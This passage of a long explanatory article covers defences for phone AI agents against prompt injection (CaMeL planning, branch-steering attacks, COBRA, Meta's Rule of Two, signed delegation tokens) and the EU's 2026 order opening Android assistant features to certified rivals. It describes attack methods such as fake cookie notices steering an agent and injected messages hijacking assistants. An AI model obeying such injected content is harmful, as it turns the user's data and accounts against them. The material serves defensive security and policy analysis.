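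Stronger models also resist attacks better without added defences, which weakens the case for accepting the drawbacks of these checks. In the same study, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an undefended GPT-4.1 and never against an undefended GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this does not show GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in large tests. A low measured rate may be good enough for an assistant that drafts shopping lists, but there is a stronger case for a guarantee when an assistant can move money.

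### Screen automation and phones

CaMeL suits tools with a clear meaning. A policy can treat "send email" differently from "read calendar", but the position of a click doesn't show whether it will log the user in or delete a file. The planner also can't take the screen as input, because the screen may contain an attacker's text.

Foerster and colleagues had the planner prepare for many possible screens in advance. A separate model then identifies which of them has appeared. The resulting programs averaged 213 lines and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and fewer than four branches for AgentDojo. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models on a benchmark of computer tasks.

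An attacker still can't add a step, but may be able to influence which branch the agent takes, which the researchers call branch steering. If the plan includes dismissing cookie notices, an advert that looks like one could lead the agent to the attacker's website. Cross-checking the screen against the page's code, or consulting a second model, makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out.

COBRA, a defence from *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026), gives each branch its own list of permitted tools and destinations. A false cookie notice might still change which branch the agent takes, but the agent could reach only the destinations permitted on that branch. If the plan needs a critical value that no authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before starting and trusts the answer for that request only.

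Published designs for phones are at an earlier stage:

- *AOHP* (2026) describes a modified version of Android that redacts sensitive data, tracks it and controls where it crosses system boundaries. Its security evidence is a case study. It also depends on accurate labels for what each service does, so false descriptions remain a problem.
- Aura, as *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) summarises it, gives each app its own isolated agent. A system agent with the highest privileges sits above them, and an "agent kernel" decides on permissions.
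- Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, a three-page workshop paper, propose basing a mobile agent's access on its task.

*AOHP* lists approvals that people can understand "without excessive interruption" as future work. Redesigning the operating system evidently doesn't make that problem go away.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Most developers won't build a custom interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a simpler rule for the period until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection. In any one session, an agent acting on its own should have no more than two of these three properties:

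- A: it processes untrusted input
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world

The rule draws on Willison's "lethal trifecta" but covers harmful changes as well as data theft. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions.

Meta gives the example of an email assistant that a spam message could turn against its owner. A developer could guard against this by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders or by giving it no access to real data. The developer could also let it write only to trusted recipients, or have the user check each draft before it is sent.

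Restricting C looks the most practical option for a phone assistant. An email assistant isn't much use without access to the user's email, and a trusted sender, such as a jealous spouse, isn't always safe.

The request to send Bob a document has all three properties if other people can edit the meeting notes. Under Meta's rule, the user would have to approve the email unless the assistant could write only to trusted recipients. A CaMeL policy could achieve the same result and could also apply different rules to different documents. Meta's rule is cruder, but a developer can apply it by listing what the agent can access.

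An agent can also change which two properties it has during a session. For example, it could search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens private files. It has to lose that ability first because it may already have read an attacker's instructions.

Meta says the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it. The rule also works poorly for agents that run in the background, when nobody is there to approve anything.

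### Credentials that name the user and the agent

CaMeL and the Rule of Two constrain the agent from the user's side. A bank or online calendar provider that receives the agent's requests can't tell whether the agent has either protection, and may not know that an agent is sending them or on whose behalf.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that users issue digital authorisations that other parties can verify. A service could then confirm that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for particular actions. This could work much like the way people already let a calendar app read their online calendar.

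In practice, the authorisation could be a token, a small digital record with a signature that reveals any alteration, which Android's "work source" lacks. For the dinner with Ana, a token might contain the following:

| Part of the token | Example | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| User | The owner of this calendar account | That the owner read what they approved |
| Agent | A named assistant from a named company | That nobody has misled the assistant since |
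| Permission | Read the calendar and add events | That the user wanted this event |
| Purpose | Arrange Thursday's dinner | That a given call serves this purpose |
| Expiry | Midnight on Thursday | That every call before then is safe |

The service can enforce the permission and the expiry exactly, for example by refusing to delete an event or to add one on Friday. The purpose is harder to enforce, because someone has to judge whether looking through the whole of next month relates to Thursday's dinner.

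A credential can't show that an action matches what the user wants, because the user grants the credential before the agent has read Ana's message or anything else. If that message misleads the agent, the credential is still valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential "does not inherently establish which specific actions are authorized".

Narrower tokens would reduce the damage a misled agent could do. A token for a single payment could fix the recipient and the amount, so the agent couldn't change either. But the user would have to approve a new token for every payment, which brings back the prompts that people stop reading.

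Tokens work best alongside a check on each action. *Agent libOS* describes a design that compares every operation with the agent's permissions, the limits of its task and its budget, then separately checks where the data is going. The token identifies whose agent is calling the outside service, and the destination check can stop that agent from sending private data to a stranger.

### Standards for agent identity

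Tokens are useful only if agents and services agree on what the tokens mean. The OpenID Foundation, whose standards let people sign in to one website with an account from another, published a whitepaper on AI agents in October 2025, announced in *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025).

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a whitepaper by South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, covers several problems that the dinner token is too simple to raise. Fast agents may ask for consent more often than people can sensibly give it. Some tasks continue long after the user has gone, so the permission has to outlast the user's session without becoming permanent. An agent may pass part of its work to another agent, which passes part of that to a third, and the final service must be able to check whether the user's permission extends that far. An agent may also act for several people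 who want different things.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same subject for organisations. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, proposed a project on it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST wants to demonstrate existing identity methods on agents, using commercially available technology, and publish a practical guide. In March, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, published its own guidance, *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026).

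NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference listing for Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a talk planned for 10 November on the feedback and next steps. The proposed guide would cover agents in enterprise settings, where an employer can decide which credentials its systems accept. A phone owner's assistant has to deal with banks, shops and messaging services, and no single employer can make that decision for all of them.

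## The EU decision on which AI assistants may act on Android

On 16 July 2026, the European Commission ordered Google to let rival AI assistants use the same Android features as Google's own services, including those for acting inside other apps. Google may require rivals to be certified before they get the most sensitive features, and much of the dispute is about how much control this leaves with Google.

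Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to features that Android controls. The law is general, so the European Commission can open "specification proceedings" to spell out what a company has to do. It opened these on 27 January 2026, with six months to finish, and published draft measures in April. The final measures are legally binding, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). But the Commission can't use this procedure to decide whether Google has broken the law or to fine it. It would have to open a separate investigation to do either.

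According to Bruegel, the EU sets such duties in advance because ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy, and by then most people might have settled on an assistant.

### What Google has to open

The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, lists 11 features.

| Feature | What a rival assistant can do | May Google require certification? |
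|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button | Open when the user presses it | No |
| Wake word | Start when the user says its name, even with the display off | No |
| Centralised app data | Search data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context-aware intelligence | Use the screen and sensors to offer unprompted suggestions | Yes |
| Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
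| Structured integration | Call functions that other apps expose | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as display brightness | Yes |
| Android's on-device models | Use them on the same terms as Google's services | No |
| The rival's own on-device models | Run them with the same hardware resources as Google's | No |
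| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary published six days after the decision, counts 12 features, probably because it lists access to Google's own apps separately, while the Commission includes this under structured integration. Rival assistants will be able to use Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone. Without this access, a rival assistant could not arrange the dinner with Ana for someone who keeps their messages and calendar in Google's apps.

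Google has to provide all of this for free, including on phones from other manufacturers. It can't require a rival to be the phone's default assistant to get access, or add unnecessary steps for the user. If Google adds something new to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Google's own services.

### Why the decision covers actions inside apps

About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android device. The Commission argues that Gemini reaches these people through Android and also has deep access that assistants installed by the user don't. An assistant that can only draft replies is less useful than one that can also send them, even if the first one writes better replies.

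Wolters Kluwer describes the interaction between a user and an assistant as a loop. The user has to be able to start the assistant, which then needs information, a way to act, and enough computing resources to respond quickly. If Gemini has an advantage at any of these stages, rivals may be unable to compete, however good they are at the others.

Giving rival assistants access only to the functions that apps expose would have left a large gap. Gemini could still have ordered dinner by operating the screen of a restaurant app that exposes none, but its rivals could not have. The Commission names AppFunctions and Computer Control as Android's current systems for the two routes, but its order covers the features themselves, so Google can't avoid it by replacing either system.

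App developers get much less control over screen automation than over exposed functions. The Commission says that both the app and the user choose which tasks to make available through exposed functions, but it mentions only the user's consent for screen automation. Computer Control has no published way for an app to refuse, so a bank that objects to Gemini operating its app may soon have the same objection to several other assistants.

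The Commission expects developers to benefit because assistants will bring them more users. That is plausible for a small shop, but in China the developers of about 150 apps refused to let ByteDance's Doubao assistant operate them, so many large developers apparently expect to lose more than they gain.

### Who certifies an assistant, and on what conditions

The Commission allows certification for five features because of their "sensitive nature". Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and must concern privacy, security and integrity. Google can't add commercial conditions, such as a share of the assistant's revenue.

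Developers can apply for certification to Google or to an independent "trusted certification authority". According to Wolters Kluwer, an assistant that passes becomes a "Qualified AI assistant", and services that aren't AI assistants have a separate route. Google approves the certification authorities and can revoke certificates.

The conditions cover what the assistant can do, how well it resists attack and how its developer manages risk. Google has to turn them into detailed terms. Wolters Kluwer quotes several of the conditions from the published measures, and each seems to call for a different kind of evidence.

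| Condition in the measures | What a certifier might look at |
|---|---|
| "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let the assistant act on the user's intent | Its results on a set of tasks with several steps |
| "adequately hardened against key agentic risks" | How often prompt injections succeed against it |
| The developer "remains abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities" | Records of security warnings and the updates that followed |
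| "policies and processes to monitor and assess the resilience of its AI assistant" | Written procedures, and evidence that staff follow them |

Wolters Kluwer objects that the Commission can't check such conditions the way it could check a technical permission. Someone has to judge what is "adequate", and if Google does, it will be judging its own competitors.

The criticism of the wording is fair, but Google could make the second condition measurable. Security firms already measure how often prompt injections succeed, though the results depend heavily on the attacker. Google's terms would therefore have to specify the attacks, the number of attempts and the pass mark. If Google only repeats the phrase "adequately hardened", a developer who fails will have little basis for an appeal.

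A published pass mark would also let people compare Gemini with its rivals. Attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded more often against Gemini 3.7 Flash than against Claude Fable 5.1, so Gemini would fail and Claude would pass if the pass mark were set between their two rates. The Commission doesn't say in its explanation whether Gemini has to meet the conditions, but it would be hard to call them non-discriminatory if Gemini were exempt.

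The reasoning condition could also exclude assistants that are safer because they do less. *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door* (Bologa, 2026) points out that a rival might protect privacy better than the user's current provider by processing data on the device or collecting less of it. A small model that only manages a calendar might suit the user well but fail a test of "advanced reasoning".

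### Suspension and appeals

Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant's access to the restricted features only if it has "a consistent body of evidence" that the assistant has engaged in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. A Wolters Kluwer commentary objects that the measures set no clear standard for this evidence and leave Google to interpret the requirement. It compares the suspension power to Google's existing tools for disabling apps remotely, which have sometimes blocked harmless apps by mistake.

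Some power to suspend an assistant quickly is necessary, because waiting weeks for a hearing would be reckless if the assistant started forwarding people's conversations to a stranger. But a wrongful suspension is also damaging, because users who lose their assistant for a fortnight may switch to Gemini and not switch back.

The wording fits a dishonest developer better than an honest one whose assistant has a newly discovered weakness. It isn't clear that a company that has just learned of a prompt injection attack has been "engaging in practices". To suspend that company's assistant, Google would have to read the phrase broadly or rely on its separate power to revoke the certificate. The final terms could allow a short suspension for a serious vulnerability, with access restored once the developer has fixed it.

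Developers can appeal against certification decisions, but Google appoints the body that hears the appeals. How well appeals protect developers will depend largely on whether that body is independent in practice and how quickly it works. The Commission gives a deadline for assessing an application but mentions none for an appeal.

### The timetable

| Date | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft certification terms for comment |
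| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| Within four weeks of each application | The certifier finishes its assessment |
| 1 August 2027 at the latest | Google opens the features, as part of Android 18 |
| 1 August 2028 at the latest | Several assistants can listen for their wake words at once, as part of Android 19 |

A developer who applies on 1 May should have an answer by 29 May. That leaves about nine weeks before the August deadline, enough time to fix a problem and apply again.

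Four weeks is reasonable for a security assessment if the tests already exist, but short if the certifier has to build them. A certificate can become outdated quickly, because companies often replace the model inside an assistant. If each new model needs a new assessment, a rival could fall four weeks behind Gemini with every update. If it doesn't, the certificate may cover a model that the assistant no longer uses.

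### What changed between April and July

The April draft already included exposed functions and screen automation. ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026) quotes the draft's description of assistants that "may take control of other apps" to carry out multi-step tasks. The main change is who may have these powers.

| | April draft | July decision |
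|---|---|---|
| Access to the most sensitive features | Equal access for all apps | Google may require certification for five features |
| Main deadline | Early 2027 | 1 August 2027 |
| Unprompted suggestions | A separate feature that any app could contribute to | No longer separate, but assistants can offer their own |
| Google's progress reports | Google supplies a public version of every report | Google supplies a public version of the final report on each feature, and of others if the Commission asks |
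| Technical access | Several measures require specific programming interfaces | Some of these now require only an equivalent ability |

The European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* contains the draft's equal-access rule, which covered both preinstalled apps and apps that users install. Under that rule, a torch app could have requested screen automation on the same terms as a well-known assistant, and only the user could have stopped it. Certification makes that much less likely.

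Wolters Kluwer regards the change to reporting as a bigger concern than the delay. If Google's reports are public, rivals can compare them with their own engineers' findings and complain to the Commission. If most of the reports stay private, the Commission has to find the problems itself. The commentary calls the first approach a "fire alarm" and the second a "police patrol", two terms from political science.

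It also prefers orders that name programming interfaces, the documented calls through which one program uses another, because outsiders can test whether such a call works. For example, the April draft told Google to create or open an interface that rivals could use to register their wake words. The final text requires only that rivals have "the ability" to register them, which Google could provide through a stable public tool or something obscure.

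However, the looser wording is less likely to become outdated when Google changes its interfaces. In September 2026, two months after the decision, Google removed the part of its AppFunctions library that let an app identify which assistant was calling. An order tied to the interfaces of July 2026 could have become outdated before any rival used them. Google must still provide complete and accurate documentation wherever rivals need an interface.

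### Google's security objections

In August, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who both work on Android security at Google, set out the company's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They welcome the certification process but describe several "loopholes".

Their strongest objection is that an app doesn't need certification to receive ambient data (live input from the microphone, camera and screen). An app that can watch the screen could see a bank balance or a login code even if it had no power to act. The boundary is also odd, because Google may require certification for an assistant that uses the screen to suggest a restaurant, but not for an app that receives the raw images.

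Google calls this "continuous, hidden background access", which seems exaggerated because the Commission requires the same conditions for user consent and awareness that apply to Google's services. If Google shows a warning whenever its own assistant watches the screen, it can show one for other apps too. Still, a warning helps only people who notice and understand it.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also write that the Commission requires a way for users to bypass certification and give any app powers such as screen automation. Neither the Commission's questions and answers nor Wolters Kluwer's commentary mentions a bypass. If Google is right, certification would protect people mainly from accidents, because a scammer who has persuaded someone to install an app can also talk them through a settings screen.

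Android could then make the user wait a day before the bypass takes effect, by which time many victims would have hung up and thought again. But rivals could argue that the ban on unnecessary steps rules out such a delay, so the Commission and Google would have to agree on what counts as necessary.

Google's complaint about outside certifiers is weaker. Google says apps could gain access through them "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers", but according to Wolters Kluwer, it approves the certifiers and can revoke certificates and suspend assistants. It seems to lack a veto over each assistant that an outside certifier approves. Google wants that veto because it has the best information about threats to Android, but a rival would gain little from an independent assessment if Google could then overrule it.

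The post cites many fraud figures, including $442 billion in global losses in one year. It also puts annual losses at roughly 1% of the world's economic output, which would be more than $1 trillion and doesn't match the first figure. The figures cover scams in general, most of which need no AI agent inside the phone. They are a reason to protect phones, but they don't measure how much risk a certified assistant would add.

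Twelve security specialists signed the post, including several from companies that test or certify products. Google says they support its call to consult cybersecurity experts, which is a narrower position than agreeing with every objection in the post.

Google's best general argument against opening these features to other assistants is the risk of prompt injection, but the calendar-invitation attacks showed that Gemini is vulnerable too. An order that admits more assistants gives attackers more targets, and some will be less secure than Gemini, though others may be more secure. This supports testing every assistant, including Google's, rather than reserving the features for one company.

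Bologa takes a similar view. Google has a commercial interest in making openness look dangerous, but that doesn't make its security claims false. Regulators should test each claim, accept those that hold up, and examine the protections Google uses for its own assistant.

### What the Commission relies on

The Commission answers that certification is only one of several protections. Users decide which assistants to install and which features each may use. Data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, still apply, as does the DMA's exception for necessary security measures.

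User consent is the least reliable of these, because even a user who chooses an assistant sensibly can't foresee a malicious message that reaches it later. Consent works best for the purpose the Commission emphasises, letting people choose a company they trust.

Companies have a reason to be careful under existing law because they may face penalties for misusing data or selling insecure products. The law is less useful against a small developer outside Europe that disappears after an incident. It also mostly takes effect after the harm is done, whereas certification can keep a carelessly built assistant out from the start.

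The security law could also conflict with the law that opens powerful features to outside agents, because it tries to keep a device's exposure to a minimum. Kleidermacher and Liderman quote DEKRA, a testing company, which sees a direct conflict between the two. The conflict is real if "minimum" means that as few programs as possible can use those features. It is much smaller if "minimum" means no more exposure than a product needs for its purpose, because a phone that offers a choice of assistants has to give more than one of them access.

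### The contrast with the Apple decision

In March 2025 the Commission applied the same article of the DMA to Apple, requiring it to open iPhone features to other companies' watches and headphones. The Commission was much stricter in that case about who could decide on access, writing that this "cannot be left to the discretion of the gatekeeper", the company that controls the platform. A gatekeeper also couldn't refuse other companies just because it didn't trust them, since nobody outside the company could verify that judgement.

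Wolters Kluwer calls the Android decision a "blatant contradiction" of this. Several of the new conditions, such as whether a developer keeps up with new vulnerabilities, depend on trust. The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival, because they let an assistant see what is in the user's apps and act on it.

According to the commentary, the Commission probably sees AI agents as a different kind of risk. That would be a good practical reason for treating them differently from headphones, which might leak a conversation if faulty but can't read someone's email and then pay an invoice. The legal reason is less clear, because Article 6(7) allows measures that protect the integrity of the operating system and its features, and in the Apple case the Commission wrote that lawmakers had rejected security and data protection as separate justifications.

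The distinction matters for agents because a hijacked assistant can harm people without damaging the integrity of the system. Changing the phone's settings arguably does damage it, but sending Ana's messages to a stranger harms two people and leaves Android working as designed. Under the narrow reading in the Apple decision, Google might struggle to justify conditions aimed at the second case, although most users would worry about that one. The Commission's full reasoning may explain the change, but in July the Commission had published only the 32 pages of measures.

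The contrast could also help Apple, which has argued that outside assistants need an intermediary on the iPhone. Apple can now point out that the Commission accepts some vetting by the platform's owner. But unlike Apple's proposal, the Android model gives approved rivals direct access.

### The court challenge and Google's preparations

Google announced on 29 September 2026 that it had appealed against the Android decision and a separate order to share search data. *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reports that the case is before the General Court in Luxembourg.

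Google's public statement is mostly about the search order, and its warning of "irreversible harm" refers to people's search queries, not to assistants acting in apps. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said the Android decision would "weaken vital security protections" (Hürriyet Daily News, *Google appeals against EU order to share data*). Google also considers Android open already (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026).

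Android is open in that anyone can install ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity, and Google says tens of millions of people use such apps on Android every day. A phone maker can also give a partner's assistant deeper access, but the phone maker chooses that assistant, and users can't give another one the same access.

An appeal to the EU courts doesn't suspend a decision unless the court orders a suspension. By early December there was no news of such an order or of a ruling, so Google still has to meet the deadlines. It must report regularly to the Commission for the next two years, but most of these reports can stay private. The draft terms due in February will therefore probably be the first detailed public evidence of how Google intends to comply.

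Two changes in Android's code would suit the new regime, though Google hasn't linked either to the EU decision. One is an access level for functions, published in August 2026, that admits any caller "Android has certified". The other hides the caller's identity from apps, so a bank would have to depend on the certifier's judgement. At the end of November, according to Google's documentation, the permission to call other apps' functions was still reserved for authorised system assistants.

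The narrower "system" access level may cause trouble because it requires a permission, and Google hasn't explained who gets it. If Gemini has the permission and rivals don't, a rival could pass every certification test and still be unable to reply to Ana in an app where Gemini can. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's demand for equally effective access.
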